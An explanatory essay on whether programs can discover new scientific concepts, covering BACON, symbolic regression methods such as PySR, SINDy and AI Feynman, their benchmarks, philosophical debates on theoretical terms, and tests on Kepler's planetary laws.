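# Can machines find new scientific concepts? The evidence from automated law discovery

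## Laws, variables and concepts: what a machine can be given and what it can find

Researchers in automated scientific discovery, a branch of artificial intelligence, build programs that find scientific knowledge in data, most often as equations. The field goes back to the late 1970s and Pat Langley's BACON, which *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) names as the first program to discover equations from data. BACON and its successors recovered more than a dozen established laws. Much of the work since then has been on symbolic regression, which means searching for both the form and the constants of a short formula that fits the data. More recent systems use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Some of these systems run as agents that can use tools and carry out experiments.

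A program can find a correct law largely because of choices made by the people who set it up. They decided what to measure, which quantities to include in the data and which operations the program could try. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) raise this problem in *From Observation to Insight* for causal discovery, methods that infer what causes what. In their original form, these methods start from a given list of variables, whereas scientists often start from images, sequences and raw instrument readings, and finding the right variables is a central part of their work.

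### Three balls on a track

Suppose balls roll along a straight track and collide in pairs. For each collision, an observer records the labels of the two balls and their velocities before and after, but nobody weighs the balls.

Ball A hits ball B, and A's velocity changes by −6 and B's by +3. When the collision is repeated at other speeds, the numbers differ, but A's change is always twice as large as B's and in the opposite direction. Then B hits ball C, and their velocities change by −6 and +2, a ratio of three to one. The observer now has one regularity for each pair, but neither applies to A and C, which have not collided.

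Now attach a number *m* to each ball and require that in every collision

*m*₁Δ*v*₁ + *m*₂Δ*v*₂ = 0,

where Δ*v* is the change in velocity. The A–B collision gives *m*_A/*m*_B = 3/6 = 1/2. The B–C collision gives *m*_B/*m*_C = 2/6 = 1/3. Multiplying the two gives *m*_A/*m*_C = 1/6, so if A hits C and changes by −6, C must change by +1. That is a prediction about a pair for which there are no data. (It concerns only the ratio. How large the changes are depends on the speeds and on how well the balls bounce.) The number is mass, and the equation is the conservation of momentum.

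Mass also reduces the number of values needed. Ten balls form 45 pairs, and without mass each pair needs its own ratio. With mass, nine numbers are enough, since one ball can serve as the unit. This works because the ratio for balls A and C equals the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C, which is a fact about the world and not a logical necessity. A similar attempt fails for friction. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982) point out in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* that a coefficient of friction belongs to a pair of surfaces, so a program that tried to assign one to each object would go wrong.

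Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* recounts that in 1867 the physicist Ernst Mach defined mass solely through the accelerations that bodies produce in one another, in a paper that was rejected. BACON.5, a version of BACON that Langley and colleagues described in 1982, received labelled objects with their initial and final velocities. It arrived at the momentum law by postulating what its designers called an intrinsic property of each object. AI-Newton, a much later program, also introduced a definition of mass.

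BACON.5's treatment of electric circuits shows that a definition of this kind can be tested against data, even though it looks circular because the program chooses the values that make the law true. The program had the current for each combination of three batteries and three wires, which were identified only by label. With the first battery, the currents were 3.4763, 4.8763 and 3.0590. BACON.5 stored these numbers as the values of a new property of the wires, their conductance, so for that battery current equaled conductance by definition. It then retrieved the stored values for the second battery, where the currents were 3.9781, 5.5803 and 3.5007. Each current was 1.1444 times the wire's stored conductance. The definition did not guarantee that this factor would be the same for all three wires. Because it was, BACON.5 could treat the factor as a property of the battery, its voltage.

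### What a program can add

Discovery systems differ in how far they go beyond what their designers supplied. The table sets out a scale, with the collisions as illustration.

| What the system adds | What it starts from | In the collision example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | Variables and the form of the law | Told that Δ*v*_A = −*k*Δ*v*_B, it finds *k* = 2 |
| A formula in given variables | Variables and permitted operations | It finds that the two changes are proportional and opposite |
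| A defined quantity | Raw measurements | It computes Δ*v* from the velocities before and after |
| A posited quantity | Measurements and labels | It assigns each ball a mass, and one law then covers every pair |
| A change of language | A format that cannot express the answer | It introduces something other than balls, velocities and numbers attached to balls |

A defined quantity is a new variable computed from variables already given, as velocity is from position and time. BACON built many defined quantities by taking ratios and products of the columns in its table. A posited quantity is a new variable that nobody measures directly and whose values a person or program infers because they make a law work. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since one can compute the ratio of two balls' masses from a single collision. Mass still differs from a defined quantity because a ball keeps its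 mass between collisions, so the same value must also fit collisions that were not used to infer it.

A change of language brings in a new kind of object, operation or principle that the old format could not express. Langley and colleagues acknowledged that BACON.5 did not do this. It recovered the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and quantity of a gas. This is a phenomenological law, meaning that it relates observable quantities without specifying what produces the relation. The kinetic theory of gases supplies the mechanism, which is the set of parts and interactions, often unobserved, that produce the law. In this case, they are colliding molecules that conserve momentum. BACON.5's table had no column for molecules, and its rules could not add one. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) put the periodic table, the electron and the structure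 of benzene in much the same class, as discoveries that needed more open-ended hypothesis generation than programs of that time could manage.

The scale ranks results by how much they add to what the designers supplied, not by how useful they are. A well-measured constant can matter more to a science than a new variable with little use.

### What the designers supply

A program's variables, operations and format determine its hypothesis space, the set of all answers it could in principle return. If the format allows only velocities and arithmetic, the program cannot find a mass for each ball, however much collision data it has. BACON.5 could find masses because one of its rules attached numbers to labels. Its hypothesis space therefore already included the general form of the concept, "some number belonging to each object", and the data determined whether such numbers existed and what they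 were.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some answers before it sees data, such as a built-in symmetry, a stock of equations or a preference for short formulas. Its effect can be very large. BACON.5 needed 515 seconds to find the momentum law with its basic rules. Two rules that reused the form of earlier laws and trimmed the data cut this to 212 seconds, and adding a rule that two similar objects should enter a law in the same way cut it to 8. Bias can also come from a grammar, a set of rules for which terms may stand together in an equation. Kramer and colleagues describe how Lagramge, a program of the 1990s, used a grammar to solve problems that its predecessor could not, including the motion of two poles balanced on a cart. Building in such expectations is legitimate, since scientists have them too, but the credit for an answer has to be divided between the search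 and the expectations.

Neural networks raise a further difficulty because it is often hard to tell what they have found. A latent variable is a number inside a trained network that summarises its input and may or may not match a meaningful quantity. A network that predicted the collisions might contain one number per ball equal to its mass, or to its mass cubed, which would work equally well. It might instead contain no such number and rely on separate patterns for separate pairs of balls. Accurate predictions would not be enough to tell these possibilities apart. Posner and colleagues cite networks trained on planetary orbits that predicted the paths accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics.

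In most tests of discovery programs, the program rediscovers a result already known to people, usually including those who designed the test. Rediscovery can show that a method works, but it is much weaker evidence that someone who didn't know the answer would have set the program up in the same way. Langley and colleagues conceded this about BACON.5's rediscovery of the momentum law. The program did not represent the fact that a collision turns the initial velocities into the final ones, and it succeeded only because people had carefully selected variables that already contained this relationship.

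Language models are also subject to leakage, in which the answer reaches the system through training text, variable names or the design of the task. In the collision puzzle, a column headed "mass" reveals the answer. A table of two labels, two initial velocities and two final velocities also reveals it, though less obviously, because a model trained on physics textbooks can recognise the exercise and recall the solution.

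### When a new concept is worth having

A program can easily posit new quantities. For example, it could give each ball a different number for every day of the week and fit the records very well. One obvious test that separates mass from such quantities is whether the quantity shortens several laws at once. Mass shortens the collision law and also appears in other laws, while the daily numbers make the description longer. Posner and colleagues similarly describe explanation as finding the fewest reusable mechanisms that account for the most observations.

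Transfer to new cases is a harder test. Einstein's *Princeton Lectures* distinguish two definitions of mass. One compares how bodies accelerate under the same force, and the other compares the forces on them in the same gravitational field. The definitions don't require the two to agree, and classical mechanics doesn't explain why they do, but very accurate experiments by Eötvös confirmed that they do. The
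quantity that a program invented to describe collisions on the track, with values 1, 2 and 6 for A, B and C, will therefore also give their relative readings on a weighing scale.

The concept should also predict something unseen, as mass did for A and C, and the prediction must be one that could have failed. Finally, other people should be able to understand and use the concept. The chemistry review quotes Valdés-Pérez's definition of discovery as "the generation of novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge", and Kramer and colleagues hold that a model which nobody can communicate to other researchers hardly qualifies as scientific. This last requirement is reasonable as long as people have to check the results and build on them, but it is open to dispute if machines come to do science for one another.

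### Could science do without posited quantities?

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, sets out an argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary. He begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks, which has exceptions such as very heavy woods and hollow iron spheres. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume, is less than the liquid's. But "specific gravity" can be replaced with "weight divided by volume" and nothing is lost. Hempel asks whether the same holds for every theoretical term. On this argument, terms that do not connect observations with other observations are not needed, and terms that do could be replaced by a law that connects the observations directly.

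The logician William Craig made the argument rigorous. He proved that, under very mild conditions, there is a method for turning a theory with both observational and theoretical words into a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. The method is crude. It lists the original theory's observational consequences, removes some of the duplicates and adopts the rest as postulates. The list is always infinite, and Craig remarked that such postulates "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

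Mass can be eliminated much more neatly from the account of collisions. It can be replaced by the rule that, for any three balls A, B and C, the ratio of velocity changes for A and C equals the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C. This rule uses only changes in velocity and yields every prediction about collisions that mass did, so economy alone is a weak reason to keep mass here. But the rule describes pairs of balls, so it gives no reason to look for a property that each ball has by itself and that might be measured on a scale.

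Frank Ramsey proposed instead to keep the structure, drop the name, and say only that there are *some* numbers, one for each ball, such that the weighted changes cancel in every collision. Hempel objects that this removes the names of theoretical entities but still asserts that the entities exist.

Hempel replies that the dilemma wrongly assumes that a theory's sole purpose is to deduce observations from observations. Theories also support inductive inference. In his example, a theory holds that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and ignites at 30 °C. None of these properties proves that a sample is phosphorus, so no observation in the theory strictly implies another, and Craig's substitute contains only logical truths. But a chemist who finds the first five properties will conclude that the sample is probably phosphorus and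 expect it to ignite at 30 °C. Without the term "white phosphorus", the theory does not support that inference. Hempel also defends theoretical terms for their economy and their heuristic fertility, which is their tendency to suggest further laws.

Philosophers have since disagreed about the phosphorus case, because inductive support, unlike deductive proof, need not carry through a chain of inferences. Hempel himself later called the picture of theories behind the essay misleading, in lectures that Lutz quotes in *On Hempel on Hempel*. The point about extension does not depend on that picture, and it also applies to machine discovery. A network that predicts every recorded collision is roughly like Craig's list. It gives the right answers for the cases it covers, but whether it helps with a new kind of case is an open question.

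### When a difference calls for a new variable

Jantzen (2021), in *Scientific Variables*, tries to turn the invention of variables into a procedure. Some new variables condense a description, as when an engineer studying how a piston moves replaces the pressures at many points in the cylinder with their average. Others expand the description by adding a way things can differ that the old variables did not capture. For these, Jantzen builds on an inference that the psychologist William Rozeboom called parameter conversion.

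When a small lead sphere at 90 °C is dropped into a large tub of water at 20 °C, the gap between the two temperatures shrinks exponentially, at a rate of 0.33 per second. An aluminium sphere follows the same form of law, but at 0.20 per second. The rate is constant within each experiment but differs between them, so it can be treated as a new variable, a property of each sphere. The collisions start in the same way, with a slope of −2 for one pair of balls and −3 for another, but finding mass takes the extra step of splitting each pair's number into a value for each ball. Jantzen observes that variables introduced like this are "born with methods of measurement", because anyone who can observe the changed relation can read off the new value.

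Relations can also vary when no hidden variable is responsible. On a cooling evening, the engines of running cars warm up while the air cools, so the two temperatures look inversely related. Among parked cars, both temperatures fall. No hidden variable links engine to air, and the contrast comes entirely from how the cars were sorted. Jantzen therefore sets three conditions. Each relation must be robust, holding in larger samples and when an experimenter intervenes. There must be identifiable circumstances in which each version holds. The systems must also share a similar causal structure. Cars and rockets fail this third condition because, although fuel burned is related to acceleration in both, no adjustment turns one into the other.

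That third condition brings in natural kinds, groupings that reflect "the structure of the natural world" rather than human interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) puts it. Jantzen uses dynamical symmetries to let a program tell whether two systems belong to one kind before it knows the relevant variables. A dynamical symmetry is an intervention that has the same effect whether one makes it and then waits, or waits and then makes it. For example, doubling a freely growing bacterial colony and then leaving it for two hours gives the same population as leaving it for two hours and then doubling it. Systems that share all such symmetries form a dynamical kind, and one can compare them statistically from recordings over time, without knowing the laws that govern them.

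In the laboratory, Jantzen ran 1,200 millilitres of water through 200 millilitres of soil and recorded a single variable, the volume that drained out. Wet and dry sand gave different curves with the same symmetry, so a variable was needed to track retained water. With retained water held fixed, sand and topsoil still differed. Half the water took about 267 seconds to pass through sand and 90 seconds through topsoil, and these times became the values of a second variable, "intrinsic resistance". Changing the setting of a pump led to a third, "pressure head". Resistance turned out to depend exponentially on pressure head, a law relating two of the new variables.

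The experiment is better evidence that the inference works than that it can be automated. Jantzen chose the apparatus and the conditions to vary, and the values of pressure head came directly from a pump control already calibrated in units of pressure. The procedure could show that the pump setting made a difference of the right kind, but a person first had to think of varying it. Jantzen also notes that pressure head is far from the general concept of pressure. It applies to one tube of soil and has no known relation to force. Getting from it to the general concept would require a further logic of abstraction, which the paper leaves for another essay.

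## How symbolic regression finds a formula in given variables

Jantzen's procedure ended with a table of variables and a law relating two of them. Symbolic regression starts from such a table. Someone has already chosen the columns and marked one as the output, and the program looks for a formula that computes that column from the others.

Most programs store a formula as an expression tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and each higher node applies an operation to the nodes below it. For example, a dropped stone falls 4.9 × *t* × *t* metres in *t* seconds. The tree for this formula has three leaves and two multiplications, which makes five nodes. The number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's length.

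The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, write formulas as strings, so an alphabet of *s* symbols gives *s*ⁿ strings of length *n*. With 14 operations and constants and three variables, that is about two trillion strings of length 10. A program can skip the many ungrammatical strings, but the rest soon become too numerous to search. One formula their program missed, for the power that two bodies radiate as gravitational waves, simplified to a string of only 16 symbols. They estimated that searching in order of length would take about two years to reach it.

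A program also needs a way to choose between formulas, because a longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better. Suppose someone records a stone's fall over two seconds, with measurement errors of about 5 centimetres.

| Formula for the distance | Nodes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 1 | 5.8 m |
| 7.35 × *t* | 3 | 2.2 m |
| 4.9 × *t* × *t* | 5 | 0.05 m |
| 4.9 × *t* × *t* + 0.02 × sin(9 × *t*) | 12 | slightly under 0.05 m |

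These formulas lie on a Pareto front, meaning no other candidate is both shorter and more accurate than any of them. The error drops sharply up to five nodes and then hardly changes, which suggests that the extra seven nodes only fit the measurement errors.

### Evolving formulas

Genetic programming searches the space of trees by imitating natural selection. A widely used version is PySR, an open-source package that Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. By default it starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes. It then repeats a short cycle:

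1. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually selects the one with the best score.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for instance by changing a constant, replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, or adding or deleting a branch. About once in a hundred cycles it instead takes two winners and swaps branches between them, which is called crossover.
3. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population. Removing the oldest and not the worst keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.

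After many such cycles, PySR simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. Without adjusting the constants, a search can easily discard the right form. For the falling stone, *k* × *t* × *t* fits worse than the constant 6.5 when *k* = 1, and fits better only when *k* is near 4.9. PySR has to simplify only occasionally, because some useful formulas evolve from redundant ones. The expression *x* × *x* − *x* × *x* equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into *x* × *x* − *x* × *y*.

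PySR also penalises formula lengths that have become too common in the population, so that the search keeps working on both short and long formulas. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each length and can suggest one, but the user can inspect the whole list.

Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists had first found empirically, using the original data where they were easily available and otherwise generating noisy data. The programs had to find the physical constants themselves. PySR found seven of the nine laws in all five of its runs. No program found Planck's law of thermal radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Two programs based purely on neural networks found none, although one had trained on billions of synthetic formulas.

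### Choosing terms from a library

Many laws describe how a system changes from one moment to the next. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method for finding such laws. It selects terms from a fixed list instead of running an open-ended search through expression trees.

The user records the system's variables at many moments and stacks the readings in a table **X**, with one row per moment. The user then chooses a library of candidate terms, such as *x*, *xy*, *z*² or sin *x*, and SINDy computes each one at every moment. This gives a wider table **Θ**(**X**), with one column per term. The method then looks for coefficients **Ξ** such that

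d**X**/d*t* = **Θ**(**X**) **Ξ**.

The terms may be nonlinear, but the unknown coefficients only multiply them, so ordinary least squares can find the coefficients. Least squares alone would give nearly every term some small coefficient. SINDy therefore sets all coefficients below a threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms drop out. The threshold controls the trade-off between accuracy and the formula's length, and the user can set it by checking predictions on data held back from the fit.

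Brunton and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose three variables change chaotically. Their library contained every product of *x*, *y* and *z* up to fifth order, giving 56 possible terms in each of the three equations, or 168 coefficients in all. The method kept only seven terms, the same seven that appear in the true equations. With noise added to the rates of change, it recovered the first equation as d*x*/d*t* = −9.9996*x* + 9.9998*y*, where the true coefficients are −10 and 10.

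SINDy is fast because the user has already chosen the variables and the library of candidate terms. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states that the method succeeds only if the user has measured the correct variables and the library is rich enough to build the true equation. The correct variables can be hard to find. In the original paper, Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulated flow past a cylinder, whose dynamics had taken experts about thirty years to explain. The simulation tracked 292,500 numbers, and SINDy found a good model in three variables. A standard statistical method supplied two of them. The third, the "shift mode", came from the earlier work that had explained the dynamics. When the researchers left out the data on the flow settling into its regular pattern, SINDy wrongly returned an equation with cubic terms.

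### Breaking a problem into smaller ones

AI Feynman exploits properties that formulas in physics often have. The variables have units, parts of the formula are low-degree polynomials, and some variables matter only through their difference or ratio. The formula often splits into factors with no variables in common. The program tests for these properties, uses any it finds to make the problem smaller, and repeats the process on what is left.

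Udrescu and Tegmark's main example is Newton's law of gravitation, written with the positions of the two bodies:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)²].

The program receives a table of forces with nine inputs. The inputs shrink as follows.

| After this step | Inputs left |
|---|---|
| Start | 9: *G*, *m*₁, *m*₂ and six coordinates |
| Dimensional analysis | 6: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* |
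| Two symmetry tests | 4: *a*, *b*, *g*, *h* |
| Separability test | 1 and 3: *a* in one problem, and *b*, *g*, *h* in another |
| Polynomial fits | none |

**Dimensional analysis** uses the fact that both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. The program looks for products and ratios of the inputs in which all units cancel. With nine inputs and three units (metres, seconds and kilograms), there are 9 − 3 = 6 such combinations. One is the mass ratio *a* = *m*₂/*m*₁, and the other five are coordinates divided by *x*₁, starting with *b* = *x*₂/*x*₁. The program also divides the force by *Gm*₁²/*x*₁², which removes its units. The hidden formula becomes *a* / [(*b* − 1)² + (*c* − *d*)² + (*e* − *f*)²].

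**Polynomial fitting and brute force** come next. The program fits polynomials of up to fourth degree, then tries strings of symbols from shortest to longest until it runs out of time. It repeats both steps after transforming the output, such as by taking its square root, logarithm or reciprocal. Here, six variables are still too many for either method.

**Symmetry tests** can check whether *c* and *d* matter only through their difference. The test increases both by the same amount, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the force changes. The data almost never contain two rows that differ in only this way, so the program trains a neural network to predict the force and runs the test on its predictions. They hardly change, so *g* = *c* − *d* can replace *c* and *d*. Similarly, *h* = *e* − *f* can replace *e* and *f*. The network is used only to interpolate, and its equations are not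 part of the final formula.

**Separability** has a similar test. If a function is a product of one part that depends on *a* and another that depends on the remaining inputs *r*, then for any reference values *a*₀ and *r*₀,

*f*(*a*, *r*) × *f*(*a*₀, *r*₀) = *f*(*a*, *r*₀) × *f*(*a*₀, *r*).

The gravitation formula passes, which gives two smaller problems.

In the **recursion** step, the program starts again from the beginning with each of these parts. The solution to the first is *a*. The second is not a polynomial, but its reciprocal is the polynomial *b*² − 2*b* + 1 + *g*² + *h*². The program then multiplies the two parts together and restores the units.

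Units save time but are usually not essential. Without them, AI Feynman still solved 93 of its 100 test problems. To find the formula for gravitation without units, it used the network six times: three times to find the coordinate differences, twice to combine *G*, *m*₁ and *m*₂ into a single product, and then once to separate that product from the rest.

### What the 2020 results measured

Udrescu and Tegmark drew their 100 problems from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. AI Feynman solved all of them. Eureqa, a commercial genetic-programming package whose method had earlier recovered conservation laws from recorded motion, solved 71. Of 20 harder equations from other textbooks, AI Feynman solved 90% and Eureqa solved 15%.

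The second comparison is fairer because Udrescu and Tegmark chose the 20 harder equations only after fixing the program's settings. They had adjusted the program while working on the first 100, which they called a training set. One of the two failures on the harder equations shows how much can depend on notation. An electrostatic formula contained 1/4π*ε*, and the factor 4π alone took seven symbols to write. They calculated that brute force would need about 100 times the age of the universe to find the formula. The search would have been quick with Coulomb's constant in place of 1/4π*ε* and a symbol for squaring. On a further set of formulas, most of them arbitrary combinations of functions with none of the regularities of physics, AI Feynman's lead was smaller, at 67% against 49%.

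For every problem, the designers supplied exactly the variables the answer needed, including physical constants, and a table of units. According to *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025), 26 of the 117 equations in the set follow from dimensional analysis without any search. The inputs were random numbers, mostly between 1 and 5, and *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) calls these ranges unrealistic. The outputs had no measurement error. AI Feynman needed a million data points to recover the gravitation formula, and could do so only if the noise was no more than about one part in 100,000.

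Later tests added noise to all the equations. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, introduced a public benchmark, SRBench, and compared 14 programs on 252 problems, including 130 with known formulas. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026) reports that AI Feynman recovered 55.8% of the benchmark's Feynman equations without noise, and 33.1%, 13.0% and 0.7% as the noise increased. The first figure is far below the original 100%, even though SRBench also accepts answers that differ from the true formula by a constant term or factor, but the two tests used different time limits and versions of the program. The drop as noise increased is easier to interpret, and it fits the way the program works. Each simplification relies on a neural network that reproduces the data very precisely, and noise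 limits that precision.

### Methods without language models in 2025 and 2026

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated SRBench with 25 methods and 24 datasets and found that no method was best on all of them. It replaced the Feynman equations with 12 smaller problems from science, most with real measurements and none with more than 236 rows. Genetic programming still does well on such data. *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (Radwan, Kronberger and Winkler, 2024) used engineering data from outside SRBench and found that Operon, a genetic-programming package, did better than two newer methods, one of them a neural network that writes formulas directly.

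Noise is still a weakness of the programs that do best on clean equations. In tests reported in *EditSR* (2026), AI Feynman, Operon and two other programs were outstanding at recovering exact formulas from clean data, but their recovery rates fell more than other programs' as noise increased. Irwin and colleagues' own program recovered 74.1% of the Feynman equations from clean data and almost none from noisy data. Programs that use language models to guide the search now score higher on the Feynman set, and *InsightSR* (2026) reached 95%, but these equations may have been in the language models' training text. Developers can also tune any program to a public test, and *ERBench* (2026) argues that new algorithms can no longer be compared fairly on SRBench because its data is public.

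In their Royal Society review, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) list noise, large numbers of variables and physically meaningless formulas among the open problems. They do not expect symbolic regression to find many new fundamental laws. They see better prospects for it in systems such as galaxies or superconductors, where people know the parts but cannot derive a simple law for the whole.

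### Answers outside the hypothesis space

All three programs choose among combinations of the columns and operations that the user supplied. If the right formula is not among them, they return a different one, which may still fit the data well. Irwin and colleagues showed this with the Fresnel integral, a function from optics that has no finite formula in sines, exponentials and logarithms. They gave 1,101 exact values of the integral to a range of symbolic-regression programs, and seven returned a formula. Six of the seven formulas matched the data to within 3.4%, but a short way beyond the data, all seven were off by 27% to 167%.

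Irwin and colleagues' own program did identify the function, because it searches for differential equations instead of finite formulas, and the Fresnel integral satisfies a differential equation with three terms. But this program's hypothesis space is also fixed. The designers, not the program, chose to use differential equations, because they knew that many functions in physics belong to that space. Similarly, PySR's users can add any operation, and PySR will then use it, but PySR cannot add one itself.

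A missing variable has the same effect, which is why velocities alone were not enough in the collision puzzle. A program that also receives the balls' labels, coded as columns of zeros and ones, can express the masses. The sum *A* + 2*B* + 6*C* gives 1 for ball A, 2 for ball B and 6 for ball C, because each ball has a one in its own column and zeros in the others. A formula that divides one such sum by another would predict every collision, but it would have about twenty nodes. An ordinary expression tree would also contain the list of masses twice, once for each ball in the collision, and nothing would ensure that the two lists agree. A posited quantity can therefore be in a program's hypothesis space and still be very hard to find, although BACON.5's rule for labels made this one easy.

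### Subexpressions as new quantities

One reply is that a program confined to its variables can still produce new concepts, because part of a formula may turn out to be a useful quantity. Dimensionless groups such as the Reynolds number are good examples. The Reynolds number of a flow is its density times its speed times a typical width, divided by its viscosity. Brunton and colleagues describe it as a rough measure of the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. The wake behind a cylinder changes from steady to regularly shedding vortices at a Reynolds number of 47. The number replaces four measurements and lets an engineer apply results from a small model in water to a large object in air.

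Another example comes from the engineer Johann Nikuradse's measurements of friction in rough pipes. The friction depends on the Reynolds number and the roughness of the pipe relative to its radius. Ludwig Prandtl combined these two inputs into one variable and rescaled the friction so that the measurements fell onto a single curve. Radwan and colleagues used both the original and the rescaled data as test problems. In the rescaled version, the program receives Prandtl's variable as its only input, so Prandtl had already done the most important step, which was finding that variable.

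Defined quantities of this kind can be real scientific advances, and AI Feynman constructs some, such as the differences between coordinates and the product *Gm*₁*m*₂. But a program that can build a useful group also builds many useless ones. Being dimensionless does not single out the Reynolds number, since its square and its reciprocal are dimensionless too. Udrescu and Tegmark had the same freedom and chose groups that involve as few of the original variables as possible. In the gravitation example this led to ratios such as *y*₂/*x*₁, one body's *y* coordinate divided by the other's *x* coordinate. That ratio helps to solve the problem, but its value changes when the origin of the coordinates moves, so it describes nothing about the two bodies. A physicist would keep the distance between them, but in AI Feynman's solution it appears only in squared form, as the polynomial *b*² − 2*b*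 + 1 + *g*² + *h*², and the program had no way to store it for the next problem.

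## Recovering Kepler's laws and gravitation from planetary data

Designers have repeatedly tested discovery programs on planetary motion for more than forty years, so very different systems can be compared on the same problem. Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion in the early seventeenth century. A planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton later derived these phenomenological laws from gravitation, a force between every two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

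### BACON.1 and the third law

BACON.1, the earliest program in the BACON series, received one column of distances *D* and one of periods *P*. It then built new columns with three rules:

1. If a column has nearly the same value in every row, report a law.
2. If two columns rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one column rises while another falls, multiply them.

The table applies these rules to modern values like those in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances are in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

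| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides them. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. This column rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies again and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant. (Jupiter's extra 0.001 is about what Newton's theory predicts, because the exact law contains the sum of the two masses and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. BACON.1 has to overlook such differences to find the law.)

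Both intermediate columns are defined quantities with physical meanings. For a circular orbit, *D*/*P* is proportional to the planet's speed and *D*²/*P* to the area it sweeps out per year, which is the subject of Kepler's second law. BACON.1 used them only as steps towards finding a constant.

Finding the law takes little work once someone has supplied the two columns. A statistician could plot the logarithm of *P* against the logarithm of *D* and see a straight line with a slope of 3/2. People without special training can also find the law. Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 students the same kind of table without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close.

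### The objection that the data were already digested

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, criticise BACON for starting from a representation that people had prepared. Kepler had many kinds of data, and each could be interpreted in many ways. In their view, BACON's designers used hindsight when they gave the program only the two relevant columns of data.

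Those columns took a good deal of theory to produce. Tycho Brahe had recorded only the positions of moving points of light on the sky, as NASA explains in its teaching material on Kepler. Mars stands opposite the Sun about every 780 days. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, the Earth gains a full lap on Mars in that time, so 1/*P* = 1/365.25 − 1/780, and Mars's period *P* is 687 days. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. If it circles the Sun, its distance is sin 46°, or 0.72, times the Earth's. Both calculations assume that the planets go round the Sun, so anyone who can fill in the table has already accepted Copernicus's main idea.

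Qin and Simon saw their experiment as support for BACON. The successful students had searched much as the program did, and their recorded thoughts showed no special creative process. Chalmers and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that a problem students can solve in about an hour cannot be the one that occupied Kepler for years. They also anticipated the defence that BACON models only one stage of discovery and that another program could prepare the data. They argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, so no "representation module" could supply the data already in the right form.

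Kepler's own history gives some support to each side. *The Origins of Kepler's Third Law*, by Madden, describes how Kepler was already looking for a relation between the radii and periods of the orbits when he wrote his first astronomical work, published in 1596. He had some version of the two columns for 22 years before he found the law in 1618. One difficulty was that the data were inaccurate. Copernicus had put Saturn at 9.17 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where the modern figure is 9.54, and the older number gives a *D*³/*P*² of 0.89 instead of 1. Kepler also had no assurance that a simple power law existed, whereas BACON.1's rules could produce little else. The objection therefore applies to the rules as much as to the columns, though the program still deserves credit for an efficient search.

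### AI Feynman and the choice of coordinates

The same question arises with AI Feynman, the program that breaks formulas into smaller parts. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Yang and colleagues tested it on 180 positions of Mars from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler compiled in 1627. The target was the equation of an ellipse around the Sun,

*r* = *p* / (1 + *e* cos *θ*),

where *r* is the distance from the Sun, *θ* is an angle and *p* sets the size of the orbit. The eccentricity *e* measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. AI Feynman found the equation, and did best when the researchers replaced the angle with its sine and cosine and removed exponentials and logarithms from the search. With cos *θ* as a column, the formula needs only one multiplication, one addition and one division. Kepler's tables had already put the Sun at the centre and the orbit in a plane.

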